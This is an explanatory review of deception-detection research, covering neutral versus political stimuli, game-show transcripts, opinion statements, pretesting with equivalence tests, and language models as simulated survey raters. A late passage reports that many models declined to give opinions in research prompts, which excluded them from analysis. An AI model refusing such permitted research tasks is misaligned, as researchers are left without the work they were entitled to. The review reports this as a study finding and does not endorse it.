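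The comparison between hidden and disclosed accuracy is safer, since both groups read the same transcripts. But each adviser had only five transcripts, and another five might have given different results. Using the same transcripts for all three advisers would have prevented unequal difficulty, but the researchers would have had to invent some of the AI's guesses.

### What the neutral topics buy

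The rate at which participants switched from their own guess to the AI's is meant to measure how much they rely on the AI. On a political topic, this rate would be hard to interpret because it could also reflect which answer they wanted to be true. Suppose a Democrat judges a Republican politician's claim false, and the AI labels it true. If she keeps her verdict, she may distrust the AI or simply dislike its answer. Or suppose she reluctantly judges a Democratic politician's claim false. If the AI labels it true, she may switch because she wanted to believe him.

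In a made-up example, a partisan participant switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the disagreements where it suits her side and 10% of those where it doesn't. If one adviser's disagreements favour her side 70% of the time, she switches in 31% of them. If an equally accurate adviser's disagreements favour her side only 30% of the time, she switches in 19%. A researcher might conclude that she trusts the first adviser more, although she is only following her party. In the real experiment, disclosing the worst adviser's accuracy reduced switching from 22% to 14% of all decisions. Partisan bias could easily hide an effect of that size or create the appearance of one.

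Neutral topics make a political motive unlikely, which helps in interpreting one of the odder results. Participants who knew that the adviser had been right only once in five transcripts still switched to its guess in 14% of their decisions. Because the transcripts were about mountaineers and human cannonballs, it is more likely that these participants had little confidence in their own guesses or paid little attention to the accuracy figure than that they liked the adviser's answers. Liking the answers would have been the obvious explanation if the transcripts had been about politics. The weekend plans that von Schenk and colleagues used in their study of AI advice have the same advantage.

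But some of the results would probably have held on political topics too. Participants read the same transcripts whether or not accuracy was disclosed to them, and random assignment should have made the two groups' political views similar on average. Partisan bias would therefore have affected both groups about equally, unless disclosure itself changed how partisan people were. Neutral topics matter more for estimating how much people trust AI in general and for comparing advisers that gave different answers.

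A neutral topic also doesn't remove the effect of people's opinions of AI. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted AI and how often they used it, which makes sense because participants' expectations of the AI influenced whether they switched.

### Nobody measured the neutrality

The researchers did not ask a similar question about the topics. Their final questionnaire covered gender, age, education, familiarity with the show and how participants had made their guesses, but not their politics or their attitudes to anything in the transcripts. The closest item was an answer option for participants who had guessed at random because they didn't know enough about the topics, but someone can know little about women in the Senate and still have strong feelings about them. It is therefore plausible to assume that the transcripts were neutral, but this assumption can't be tested with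 the study's data.

The researchers did not try to remove all prior knowledge. They recruited only Americans so that participants would recognise the show's many references to American history and culture. Knowing the height of Mount Whitney, for example, helps a reader to catch an impostor. A neutral topic therefore had to be one that the judges knew something about but had no stake in.

The paper also offers little support for its argument for avoiding political topics. Bhattacharya and colleagues write that the lie detection literature has documented motivated reasoning extensively, but neither of the two works they cite is about lie detection. Kunda's 1990 review concerns reasoning in general, and *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* (Kahan, 2015) is about politics. They cite the same two works when they criticize studies that use political deepfakes, which they think invite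 motivated reasoning. Woon's experiments with politicians' statements would have been better evidence, as would the experiments in which partisans watched a politician dodge questions. The concern is justified, but the citations don't establish how large the problem is in lie detection.

### Choosing one speaker among three

The show's format probably protects against motivated reasoning more than the topics do. All three Abels claimed the same career, the same five children and the same award, so a judge who dislikes senators has no more reason to disbelieve Number One than Number Two.

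In signal detection terms, the judge forms an impression of how truthful each contestant seems and picks the one who seems most truthful. A preference that applies equally to all the contestants can't affect this choice. Suppose her impressions of the three are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. If she dislikes the biography and this lowers every impression by 0.5, they become 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, and she still picks the first contestant. In an ordinary true-or-false task with a cut-off at 0.5, the same dislike would change her verdict on the second speaker from "true" to "false". Truth bias also disappears, because she has to reject two of the contestants however trusting she is.

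Much of the benefit that Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute to neutral topics would therefore remain if the topics were political. If three people each claimed to have organised the same presidential campaign, a judge's opinion of the candidate would hardly help her choose between them.

Opinions could still matter when the contestants' answers differ. The second Abel joked that the only discrimination she had found in the Senate was in the men's gymnasium. A reader who is sure that women in the 1950s Senate had a hard time might take this as a sign that she had never worked there, while another might think a real senator would say it. Hazra and Majumder also noticed that some of the panel's questions showed gender or racial bias, which could lead readers' own views to affect their judgments. A neutral topic like mountaineering is still useful because it avoids most of this.

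The format also makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. Bhattacharya and colleagues compare the transcripts to discussions on question-and-answer websites such as Quora and Reddit, and their examples of lies in text include misleading posts about vaccines and climate change. But when people argue about a vaccine online, some write that it works and others that it doesn't, and the reader may badly want one side to be right. The game show removes this difference between speakers, which is what would make motivated reasoning a problem on such a website. Motivated reasoning may therefore distort scores on the transcripts less, but those scores are a poor guide to how well people judge a real argument about vaccines.

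Percentages from a choice of three are also not comparable with those from a true-or-false task, because a guesser gets 33% in one and 50% in the other. To convert them, we can use the bell-curve model behind d′ and assume that the judge has no preference for a particular contestant. The chance of picking the right one is then

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)² dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The first factor gives how likely the honest contestant is to make an impression of strength x, and Φ(x)² is the chance that both impostors make a weaker one. The integral adds this up over all values of x, and it equals one third when d′ is zero.

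The table applies this to the published scores. The last column shows the score an unbiased judge with the same d′ would get on a balanced true-or-false task.

| Judge | Correct out of three | d′ | True-or-false equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants before advice, 15 transcripts | 35% | 0.06 | 51% |
| GPT-4, best result of Hazra and Majumder, 150 sessions | 39% | 0.21 | 54% |
| The show's own panel, 150 sessions | 41% | 0.27 | 55% |
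| GPT-4 in Bhattacharya and colleagues, 132 transcripts | 56% | 0.75 | 65% |

The panel's d′ of 0.27 is close to the 0.23 from Bond and DePaulo's averages, even though the panellists had experience, an audience and a chance to ask questions. The readers did much worse than the panel, but they saw only 15 transcripts, which the researchers had selected based on whether GPT-4 had judged them correctly. GPT-4 got six of those 15 right, or 40%, so comparing its overall 56% with the readers' 35% greatly exaggerates its advantage.

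### GPT-4's score and newer models

The 56% comes from early work with language models, and it depends on which transcripts were selected as well as on the model. Hazra and Majumder got only 34.7% from GPT-4 when they gave it the rules and two worked examples. Their best version, which first had GPT-4 check every answer for ambiguity, overconfidence, half-truths and contradictions with the affidavit, reached 39.3%. Removing sessions that the panel had decided by looks or voice probably made the 132 transcripts easier for a model that could only read, though it may not explain the whole difference.

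Newer models have not done noticeably better on other material. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 true and false statements in text. The statements came from cheating interviews, court trials, hotel reviews and people's opinions of their friends. The models got 54.6% right, about the same as people usually get. This is weaker than GPT-4's 56% on the game show, where chance was 33%.

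The researchers also gave the models scientific papers on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy stayed at 54.5%, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32% with one theory to 88% with another. Like human judges, the models differed much more in how often they answered "true" than in how well they detected lies. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had tested an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in 12 studies. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about people's feelings toward their friends.

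Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, also studied *To Tell the Truth*, but with video and sound instead of text. They trained a model on clips from four countries' versions of the show, and it classified 64.65% of the American clips correctly. But two thirds of those clips show impostors, so a model that labelled everyone a liar would have scored 66.7%. The clips averaged less than four seconds, and the model judged each one separately, so it could not compare three people's answers to the same question, as a reader of the Hackett transcript can.

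Higher figures mostly come from models trained on labelled examples of the kind of lie in question. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 models, including text classifiers of this kind, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%. Large language models did no better than older methods, and the researchers suggest a ceiling of 70–75% under current research practices. That ceiling may be too low for the newest models, because only 12 of the reports analysed used large language models. It may also be too high for older models, because fewer than a quarter of the models the researchers reviewed had been tested on data from a separate source, and accuracy tended to be lower on such data.

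It is unclear from these results how well a current model would do on the game-show transcripts. Hazra and Majumder have published their transcripts, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers. A fair test would need transcripts that are not online and a human comparison group that reads the same ones.

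## Other neutral material, and the opinion statements it replaces

Many lie detection datasets use the kind of topic that Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) describes how researchers often ask people for their opinions on abortion, the death penalty, euthanasia or gay marriage. Participants argue for what they really think and also for the opposite, as if they meant it. This gives researchers equal numbers of truths and lies without having to stage a theft or check a story, because almost everyone already has an opinion on these topics.

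Opinion statements don't have to be about controversial topics. *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2024) mentions datasets in which people gave true or false opinions about abortion and about their best friend. Someone judging whether these statements are true probably has a view on abortion but has never met the speaker's friend.

### How agreement can pass for sincerity

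A judge deciding whether a speaker believes what he says about abortion may be influenced by her own opinion, even though it should be irrelevant. She may find arguments on her own side more convincing and infer that someone who argues so well must mean it. She may also overestimate how many people share her opinion, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

The false consensus effect can bias her verdicts even if she has no wish to favour her own side. Suppose that a share s of the speakers really hold an opinion, and that half of all speakers, picked at random, have to lie. The people who claim the opinion are then the honest half of those who hold it and the lying half of those who don't, so

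P(honest | claims the opinion) = (s/2) / [s/2 + (1 − s)/2] = s

A judge who thinks that 65% of speakers share her opinion should therefore give a speaker who claims to share it a 65% chance of being honest, and a speaker who claims the opposite opinion a 35% chance. If her d′ were 0.23, the value from Bond and DePaulo's averages, her best strategy would be to believe almost everyone who claims to agree with her and almost no one who claims to disagree.

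This strategy works if the speakers really are that one-sided. Suppose 80% of the participants at a university support Covid vaccination. Then 80% of the truth-tellers will argue for it and 80% of the liars will argue against it. A judge who believes every supporter and disbelieves every opponent will be right 80% of the time without noticing any sign of deception. A judge who opposes vaccination and does the reverse will be right 20% of the time.

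To measure this bias, researchers would need to ask judges for their own opinions and compute c separately for speakers the judges agree with and those they disagree with. Perez Santangelo and Solovey did something similar with Argentine politicians' statements and found a large shift in c, but their judges assessed whether the statements were true. People may be better at setting their opinions aside when judging only whether a speaker is sincere.

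### Interviews that test an opinion

Some researchers study false opinions because those are the lies they want to detect, and lies about neutral topics such as weekend plans can't replace them. In *Combining the Devil's Advocate Approach and Verifiability Approach*, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2023) explain that practitioners want to know, for example, whether a person at a border is really against terrorism.

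Their method, the devil's advocate interview, has two main questions. The interviewer first asks for all the reasons behind the person's stated opinion, then asks them to imagine holding the opposite view and argue for it. People usually have more and better arguments for what they believe, so truth-tellers should answer the first question better. Liars really hold the opposite view, but they prepare for the first question and try to sound consistent, so their two answers should be of similar quality.

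Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, tested this with 171 people. A questionnaire covered six controversial topics, including abortion, immigrants and the Israel/Palestine conflict. The experimenter picked a topic on which the participant had a strong opinion and told them either to defend that opinion or to pretend to hold the opposite one. Some participants also saw an actor argue for the opinion they were about to claim. Of the 40 who rated their agreement with him, truth-tellers averaged 6.6 out of 7 and liars 2.4, which suggests that the liars disagreed with the opinion they claimed.

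Raters who did not know who was lying scored the answers from 1 to 7. Truth-tellers' first answers scored 1.39 points higher than their second for eloquence, a combination of plausibility, immediacy and clarity, while liars' two answers differed by 0.19. For passion, the differences were 1.60 for truth-tellers and 0.01 for liars.

These effects are sizeable (d = 0.72 and 0.96), but a test based on them would catch fewer liars than the paper implies. Leal and colleagues equate a d of 0.80 with 79% correct classifications. In the bell-curve model, 79% is the share of liars who score below the average truth-teller, and the best single cut-off would classify only about 66% of people correctly.

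The raters' opinions could also have affected the scores. The definition of plausibility included whether an answer sounded "reasonable and genuine", and people usually find arguments they agree with more reasonable. Subtracting one answer's score from the other makes this problem worse, because the two answers argue opposite sides. If a rater scores arguments she likes half a point too high and those she dislikes half a point too low, the difference rises by a full point for speakers who claim her opinion and falls by a full point for those who claim the opposite. If 80% of speakers really shared her opinion, this bias alone would put truth-tellers 1.2 points ahead of liars, as far ahead as they were for eloquence.

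The results suggest that the actual bias was smaller. The same rater would have put truth-tellers 0.6 points ahead on the first answer alone, but truth-tellers were only 0.16 points ahead among participants who did not see the actor. Researchers could still easily rule out the problem by having equal numbers of truth-tellers and liars argue each side. The 2023 experiment matched liars and truth-tellers by topic, partly because some topics may be easier to argue about, but that is not enough if the truth-tellers mostly support vaccination and the liars mostly pretend to oppose it.

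### Material without an obvious side

The table compares opinion statements with five other kinds of material that researchers have used.

| Material | How researchers know the truth | Was neutrality an aim? | Bias that could still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on controversial issues | Speaker's own report | No | Judge's own opinion |
| Weekend plans | Writer's own report | Yes | How ordinary the plan sounds |
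| Events in the writer's life | Writer's own report | No, they chose events people lie about | Moral disapproval |
| Commonly misunderstood facts | Writer's own report of what they believe | No, a by-product | Judge's own belief about the fact |
| Descriptions of news stories | What was on the speaker's screen | Partly, they wanted judges without a motive | Politics in some stories |
| Game-show promises | What the contestant then did | No, they wanted high stakes | Stereotypes and liking |

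The game-show transcripts from *To Tell the Truth* are like the last two kinds, since researchers don't have to rely on the speaker's word.

### Plans for the weekend

von Schenk and colleagues chose weekend plans partly for their neutrality and partly because they wanted varied answers for training a lie detection algorithm. They asked 986 people to describe something they really intended to do, along with a short argument that it was true. Each writer then saw four other people's activities and marked those they were not going to do. The researchers picked one of the marked activities at random, and the writer had to claim it as their own plan, with a £2 bonus if a later judge believed it. After removing unusable answers and some writers, the researchers had 1,536 statements, half of them false.

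Borrowing the lies from other people's real plans is a good way to limit bias, because the same activities can appear in true and false statements. A judge who finds hiking trips more believable than church services gains little from that preference. The balance isn't perfect, since writers could only receive an activity they weren't planning. Very common plans, such as watching television, are probably rarer among the lies, so a judge who distrusts unusual plans might gain a small advantage.

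The algorithm was based on BERT, a Google language model that is small by current standards. It classified 67% of the statements correctly, compared with 46% for unaided judges. It identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.94 and a c of about +0.40. Unlike the judges, it was therefore biased towards classifying statements as lies. Some of its success may come from the order in which the statements were written. Writers always told the truth first, without knowing that a lie would follow, so they may have been more practised or more tired when they wrote the lies.

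von Schenk and colleagues then tested how people use such an algorithm, with 510 judges in each of four groups. The instructions said that it did better than humans on average but, as Bhattacharya and colleagues point out, did not disclose the 67%. One group worked without the algorithm, and another automatically saw its prediction. In the other two groups, judges could request the prediction for £0.05, but one of these groups never received it and got the money back.

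| Judges | Accused the writer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| Saw the prediction automatically | 30% | 56% |
| Could buy it and did | 58% | 58% |
| Could buy it and did not | 20% | 47% |

Only about a third of judges asked for the prediction. Those who received it after asking followed 85% of the "lie" predictions and 94% of the "truth" predictions. Judges who were shown the prediction without asking followed only 40% of the "lie" predictions but 87% of the "truth" predictions.

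The researchers suggest that the people who would not have asked for the prediction ignored it. The results fit this explanation well. If 30% of judges behaved like the buyers and the other 70% accused a fifth of writers whatever the prediction was, judges would accuse the writer after about 40% of "lie" predictions and 16% of "truth" predictions. The actual figures were 40% and 13%.

Judges who asked for a prediction didn't seem to be more suspicious in general. Among judges who could not get one, those who had asked accused 28% of writers and those who had not asked accused 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

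The plans were not political, so judges who ignored a "lie" prediction were probably reluctant to accuse a stranger or confident in their own verdict.

### Events from the writer's own life

Most liars mix lies with truth rather than invent a whole story. For *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them in the previous two years and a version of the same event with lies in it, in random order. The participants then marked their lies and rated how deceptive and important each one was.

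Each person wrote about the same event twice, once truthfully and once deceptively. This removes many differences that could otherwise reveal the lies, such as one writer having a better vocabulary or a more exciting story. About two thirds of a typical deceptive account was true, and many of the lies came from the writer's own past experiences. A fine-tuned language model, Llama-3-8B, distinguished the two versions with 64% accuracy.

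However, the researchers chose the eleven events they offered for their relevance to lying, not for neutrality. The events included cheating on a partner, cheating in an exam and taking the bus or train without a ticket. About a fifth of participants had experienced none of them and picked some other memorable event. Party politics plays little part in these stories, but many judges will disapprove of an unfaithful partner and may be less willing to believe anything that person writes.

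The instructions create a more serious problem for anyone who wants to show these accounts to judges. Participants had to lie to gain an advantage, for example by convincing a partner that they had not been unfaithful or by describing a car accident so that it was not their fault. The true version of such an event often contains an admission, and the false version a denial or an excuse. A judge or an algorithm could therefore do well just by believing confessions and distrusting excuses. This doesn't apply to every event. An account of a job interview, the most common event on the list, is more likely to contain exaggerated experience than a denial.

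It is also less clear what counts as a correct verdict. If a woman describes a real operation but exaggerates the side effects to get more money from her insurer, a sympathetic judge may notice the exaggeration and still call the account true. Accounts that researchers label as true may also contain lies. Loconte and Kleinberg cite an earlier study in which participants wrote about their friends and then marked what was deceptive. The participants marked 37% of the text in the deceptive statements and 29% in the supposedly truthful ones. Loconte and Kleinberg suspect that the study's design was partly responsible.

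### Facts that many people get wrong

Velutharambath and colleagues wanted to separate lying from being wrong. They had people argue for factual claims, such as that camels store water in their humps, and counted an argument as deceptive only if the writer did not believe the claim. Someone who believes the claim about water is honest when arguing for it and deceptive when arguing for the correct claim, that the humps store fat.

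The claims came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The researchers picked 50 questions that they expected to divide people, and had participants rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. They then scored each question with this formula:

S = [0.8 × (n₅ − n₁) + 0.2 × (n₄₋₅ − n₁₋₂)] / N

Here n₅ and n₁ are the numbers of people who chose 5 and 1, n₄₋₅ and n₁₋₂ are the numbers who chose the top two and bottom two ratings, and N is the total. If 60 people out of 100 choose 5 and 40 choose 1, S is 0.2. If the group divides evenly, S is zero. The researchers kept the 30 questions on which people's beliefs varied most, to get both honest and deceptive arguments.

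The formula would need to change before anyone used it to choose neutral topics. S is also zero if all 100 people choose 3 because they have no idea, so a topic that splits people into two firm camps gets the same score as one on which nobody has an opinion.

The first version of the dataset was in German, and participants reported their beliefs only after writing. But arguing for a claim can make people believe it, because defending something they think is false is uncomfortable. In the later German and English versions, participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing. The researchers also prepared a correct and an incorrect version of every claim.

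Few judges will care whether camels store water, but many will have a belief about it. A judge who knows the right answer may think that anyone who argues for the wrong one is lying. If the writers' beliefs are evenly divided, this won't improve her score, because half of the people who argue for each answer believe it, by the same calculation as for opinions. Her knowledge only distracts her from any evidence in the text about whether the writer is sincere.

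The language models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested made the same mistake. They labelled most arguments as honest, and their explanations often relied on whether the facts were correct. Models that did well on other datasets performed close to chance on this one. The researchers conclude that much of the earlier success came from accidental features of the data collection. That seems plausible, given the possible clues in the weekend plans and the life events, though newer models might find signs of lying that these models missed.

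The researchers chose facts that can be checked, and neutrality was a side effect. They regard it as a drawback, because writers had little personal stake in the claims. Some topics may not be fully neutral. One question was whether organic farming uses pesticides, and the answer could matter to a judge who pays extra for organic food.

### When researchers can see the truth for themselves

Researchers have to take the writer's word for whether a statement about plans, memories or beliefs is true. In *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) avoided this problem by controlling what the speaker saw. Each speaker had 30 seconds to describe a headline and picture from the front page of the *New York Times*. In another recording, the screen was blank and the speaker could make up a story. Speakers earned $10 whenever a viewer believed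 the speaker was looking at real news.

The researchers wanted to show that people fail to detect lies "even without the motivation to believe them". On average, viewers were right 50% to 53% of the time, although one group thought they had got about 68% right. Viewers paid attention to the wrong clues. They were more likely to believe speakers who said more, but those speakers were more likely to be lying.

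In a later experiment, viewers could recommend one video to someone else. Between 58% and 62% of the videos they recommended were lies, even though some viewers earned money only if they chose a true one. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy argue that false news can therefore spread without anyone wanting it to be true.

The researchers took their headlines from every front-page story with a photo published exactly six months before the first recordings. This rule kept their own preferences out of the selection, but it also meant that the headlines included political stories, such as Ireland's vote on abortion and the death of a Palestinian baby in Gaza.

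The invented stories are more of a problem because the speakers alone chose the topics. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's published transcripts, three of the ten false videos in the first experiment were about Donald Trump or the American midterm elections, and none of the ten true ones were. Two of the false stories made Trump look bad. A Trump supporter who rejected both and guessed on the other 18 videos would get 55% right on average, while an opponent who believed both and guessed on the rest would get 45%. That ten-point gap is much larger than the viewers' average advantage over chance.

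This probably doesn't affect the main finding, since supporters' gains and opponents' losses would partly cancel out, and accuracy was also poor in a second experiment with 84 new videos. But it could seriously mislead anyone who used the first set of videos to compare groups of viewers. Asking speakers to invent a story about a given subject, such as sport, would have kept politics out of the lies.

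*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) uses a setting with much more money at stake, the British television show *Golden Balls*. In the final round, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averages over £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% of the 430 in the study stole.

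The choice shows whether a contestant kept their word, but not whether they were lying when they gave it. Somebody could sincerely promise to split, then steal because they worried that the other person would. A viewer who judged that promise sincere would be right but would be marked wrong.

Viewers have no political reason to want a stranger to split, but they can see and hear the contestants, so they may trust a friendly face or an accent like their own. Men were 10% more likely to steal than women, and contestants above the median age were 30% less likely to steal than younger ones. A viewer who relies on a stereotype that older women are trustworthy may therefore score well without learning anything from what the contestants say. Transcripts would hide faces and voices, but not everything contestants reveal about themselves.

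Researchers also used the show to test when people accept advice. An algorithm predicted the contestants' choices better than viewers did, and the researchers flagged four of 20 videos as very likely to end in "steal" or "split". Three of the four flags were correct. Flags changed viewers' predictions much more when shown before the video than after it. People evidently hold on to a first impression even when they have no party to defend. If partisans ignored a fact-check shown after they had judged a politician's claim, some of their resistance might have the same cause. Researchers could estimate how much by running the same test on neutral material.

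## Testing neutrality, and controlling bias without it

Researchers chose most of the neutral topics described so far because they seemed neutral. Weekend plans and mountaineers are sensible guesses, but a topic is neutral only for a particular group of judges at a particular time. For example, merely joining Team Spain gave people a stake in Spain's Nobel Prizes.

Policies can change in the same way. In a 2013 experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, people read arguments about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, an immigration bill. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants moved towards their party's position only if the researchers had told them that the parties were polarised on the issue. Being told this also affected how strong they found the arguments.

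A topic's neutrality can also change with the news. *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues, 2021) calls news content a "moving target". In 2019, a story about face masks would have made a good neutral stimulus for most Americans, but a year later it would have made a very poor one. Researchers who reuse somebody else's neutral topics therefore have to test them again.

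Intuition is a poor substitute for testing, because participants in Reins and Wiegmann's *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies* expected far more partisan bias than they showed.

### What to ask in a pretest

In a pretest, a separate group of people rates the possible stimuli before the experiment begins. Pennycook and colleagues recommend this because researchers' biases can easily affect which items they choose. For example, they pretested 224 true and false headlines about American politics and COVID-19. In one question, they asked participants to assume that a headline was accurate and to rate, from 1 to 6, how favourable it would be to Democrats or Republicans.

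That question works well for finding partisan headlines but less well for finding neutral ones. The scale has no option for "neither", and an average near its midpoint of 3.5 can come from people who see no lean or from people who see opposite leans. A false headline about Michigan legislators passing a law on human microchipping averaged 3.51, yet many readers would badly want that story to be false.

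Researchers pretesting neutral topics should therefore also ask raters how much it would matter to them if the statement were true. Third, they should ask how familiar the subject is, because supporters of different parties may have heard different things about it. Thaler's results show why researchers need to measure this. He chose a question about gun laws and one about gender as political topics, but the average guesses of Republican and Democratic supporters were far apart on gun laws (230 and 184) and almost the same on gender (3.06 and 3.09).

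To measure political lean, Perez Santangelo and Solovey had 1,210 people rate statements by Argentine politicians on two sliders, one for how well the statement fitted the views of right-wing voters and one for left-wing voters. They needed only the difference between the two ratings. Someone looking for neutral topics should keep both ratings, since a difference of zero can mean that neither side would claim the statement or that both would.

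Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, used a smaller panel of five Democrats and five Republicans, who rated how each statement, if true, would make them feel about each party's candidates and causes. The researchers labelled a statement as favouring neither party if both groups saw no advantage for either, or if the groups contradicted each other. This was reasonable for their purposes, but a statement that each party thinks helps its own side would be a bad neutral stimulus.

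These ratings show what people think of a statement, which may differ from how they judge whether it is true. The last step is to have people like the eventual judges decide whether each stimulus is true, and to compare the two parties' answers. Here the party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the two parties' shares of "true" answers.

Researchers who want partisan topics sometimes run a pilot study to check that the topics divide people. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Jackson and Hoewe on mask mandates and critical race theory, in which a pilot survey confirmed that both topics polarised people. Bhattacharya and colleagues had no equivalent check that their game-show topics did not polarise people. That check would have been much harder to do well, because showing that the parties barely differ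 takes far more people than detecting a large difference. If the parties differ by 30 points, a pilot with 50 people from each will usually reveal it.

### Showing that a gap is small

Suppose that 200 Democrats and 200 Republicans each judge one statement, and that 57% of both groups call it true, the average in the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected. The observed gap is zero. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is

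SE = √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 200) ≈ 0.05

The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed gap, from about −8 to +8 points, so the pretest is compatible with a real gap of 8 points in either direction. If the real gap were 8 points, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would miss it in nearly two thirds of pretests this size. A finding of "no significant difference between the parties" is therefore weak evidence that the gap is small.

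An equivalence test is a better choice. The researcher decides in advance on the largest gap that would be acceptable, and accepts the item only if the whole 90% interval is within that margin. With a margin of 5 points and 200 judges per party, no item with about 57% "true" answers can pass, even if the observed gap is exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of passing an item whose real gap is zero, the researcher needs this many judges from each party:

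n = 2 × 0.57 × 0.43 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,680

With 1.645, an item whose real gap is 5 points has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. With 1.282, the interval has a 10% chance of crossing the upper margin and a 10% chance of crossing the lower one, which leaves an 80% chance of passing. That 80% assumes a real gap of exactly zero, which is optimistic. If the real gap is 2 points, which most researchers would accept, an 80% chance of passing requires about 3,400 judges per party.

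A margin of 5 points is not especially strict. In the worst case, every true statement leans towards one party and every false statement towards the other. A 5-point gap on each statement would then make the parties' accuracy scores differ by 5 points, which is more than the 4 points by which Bond and DePaulo's judges beat chance.

### Pooling items

Few lie detection researchers can recruit 3,360 people to check a single transcript. They can do much better by having each judge rate several items and testing the average gap across those items.

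Twenty answers from one judge are worth less than twenty answers from different judges, because some people say "true" to nearly everything. If ρ is the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between judges, and each judge rates k items, the number of judges needed is the single-item number multiplied by

[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

Differences between judges accounted for 12% of the variation in the 45,000 judgements described earlier. With ρ = 0.12 and k = 20, the multiplier is 0.164. The table gives the number of judges needed from each party for an 80% chance of passing when the real gap is zero.

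| Largest acceptable gap | One item | Average of 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 420 | 70 |
| 5 points | 1,680 | 275 |
| 3 points | 4,665 | 765 |

A pretest with 275 judges per party is feasible, but it only shows that the average gap across items is small. A set in which ten items favoured Democrats by 20 points and ten favoured Republicans by 20 points would pass easily. Anyone who later used half of the items could end up with a badly slanted set.

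The researcher should therefore also look at how much the gaps vary between items. With 200 judges per party, chance alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 7, the real gaps have a standard deviation of about 5 (variances add, so the real variance is about 49 − 25 = 24). Around a third of the items would then have real gaps of more than 5 points, although the researcher couldn't reliably identify which ones from the pretest.

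An average can also hide a difference in knowledge. If Democrats accept more of the true statements than Republicans do and fewer of the false ones, the two gaps cancel out. The set would look neutral, but Democrats would score higher. Researchers therefore need to calculate the gap separately for true and false statements.

When items are picked for having the smallest gaps, some will have been picked by luck. An item with a real gap of 8 points has about a 27% chance of showing a gap under 5 in a sample of 200 judges per party, so the final set needs a second test with new judges.

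### Language models as raters

Recruiting all these people is expensive, and some researchers already use language models to simulate survey participants. Researchers could prompt a model to rate thousands of possible stimuli as a Democrat or a Republican would. This would be useful only if the model's answers show the same biases as people's.

Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political motivated reasoning, which had involved 8,558 people. The original researchers had tried to make participants reason towards their party's position or towards an accurate answer. No model's average answers correlated strongly with the human averages across the conditions of any experiment.

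The main tests did not assign the models a party or any other identity, so their failure to defend one is perhaps unsurprising. But in the one experiment where Pate and colleagues described a person's demographics in the prompt, doing so did not fix the problem.

The models also often declined to give an opinion. Only three of the ten answered often enough to be included in the analysis of all four experiments, and refusals depended partly on what information the prompt contained. Pate and colleagues suggest that models may be able to substitute for people only in some settings, such as on uncontroversial topics. They would then be of little help in a pretest, which is meant to find out whether a topic is uncontroversial.

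Hoq and Weninger (2026) report more encouraging results in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. They used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For each rating, they gave three models a description of the participant, including political affiliation, and asked them to predict the participant's rating. People rated headlines from their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines from the other side. In the models' predictions, the gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and zero for Llama 3.2, a very small model.

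A researcher who pretested the headlines with Llama would conclude that all of them were neutral. Yet Llama did fairly well at estimating how much AI-generated credibility labels changed the ratings of participants who saw them, and its estimates correlated with the real changes at 0.72. A model can evidently resemble people in one respect and miss their partisanship completely, so researchers would have to validate it on party gaps specifically.

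GPT-5.2's result is also an average over headlines. To choose stimuli, researchers need to know which items divide people, and a model could get the average right while misjudging many individual headlines.

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found errors of this more specific kind. They had a language model replace emotive words in liberal opinion headlines from the news channel MSNBC with milder ones. The change made no difference to how 179 Republicans rated the headlines. But when six models, including GPT-5, rated them as simulated conservatives, the change affected the ratings from all six. A researcher who relied on the models might have concluded that softer wording makes a partisan headline more neutral.

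In a second experiment, the researchers changed the framing as well as the wording. This did make conservatives trust the headlines more, without making liberals trust them less. Three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. All six predicted a stronger effect among people who identified strongly with their political side, but this difference did not appear in the human data.

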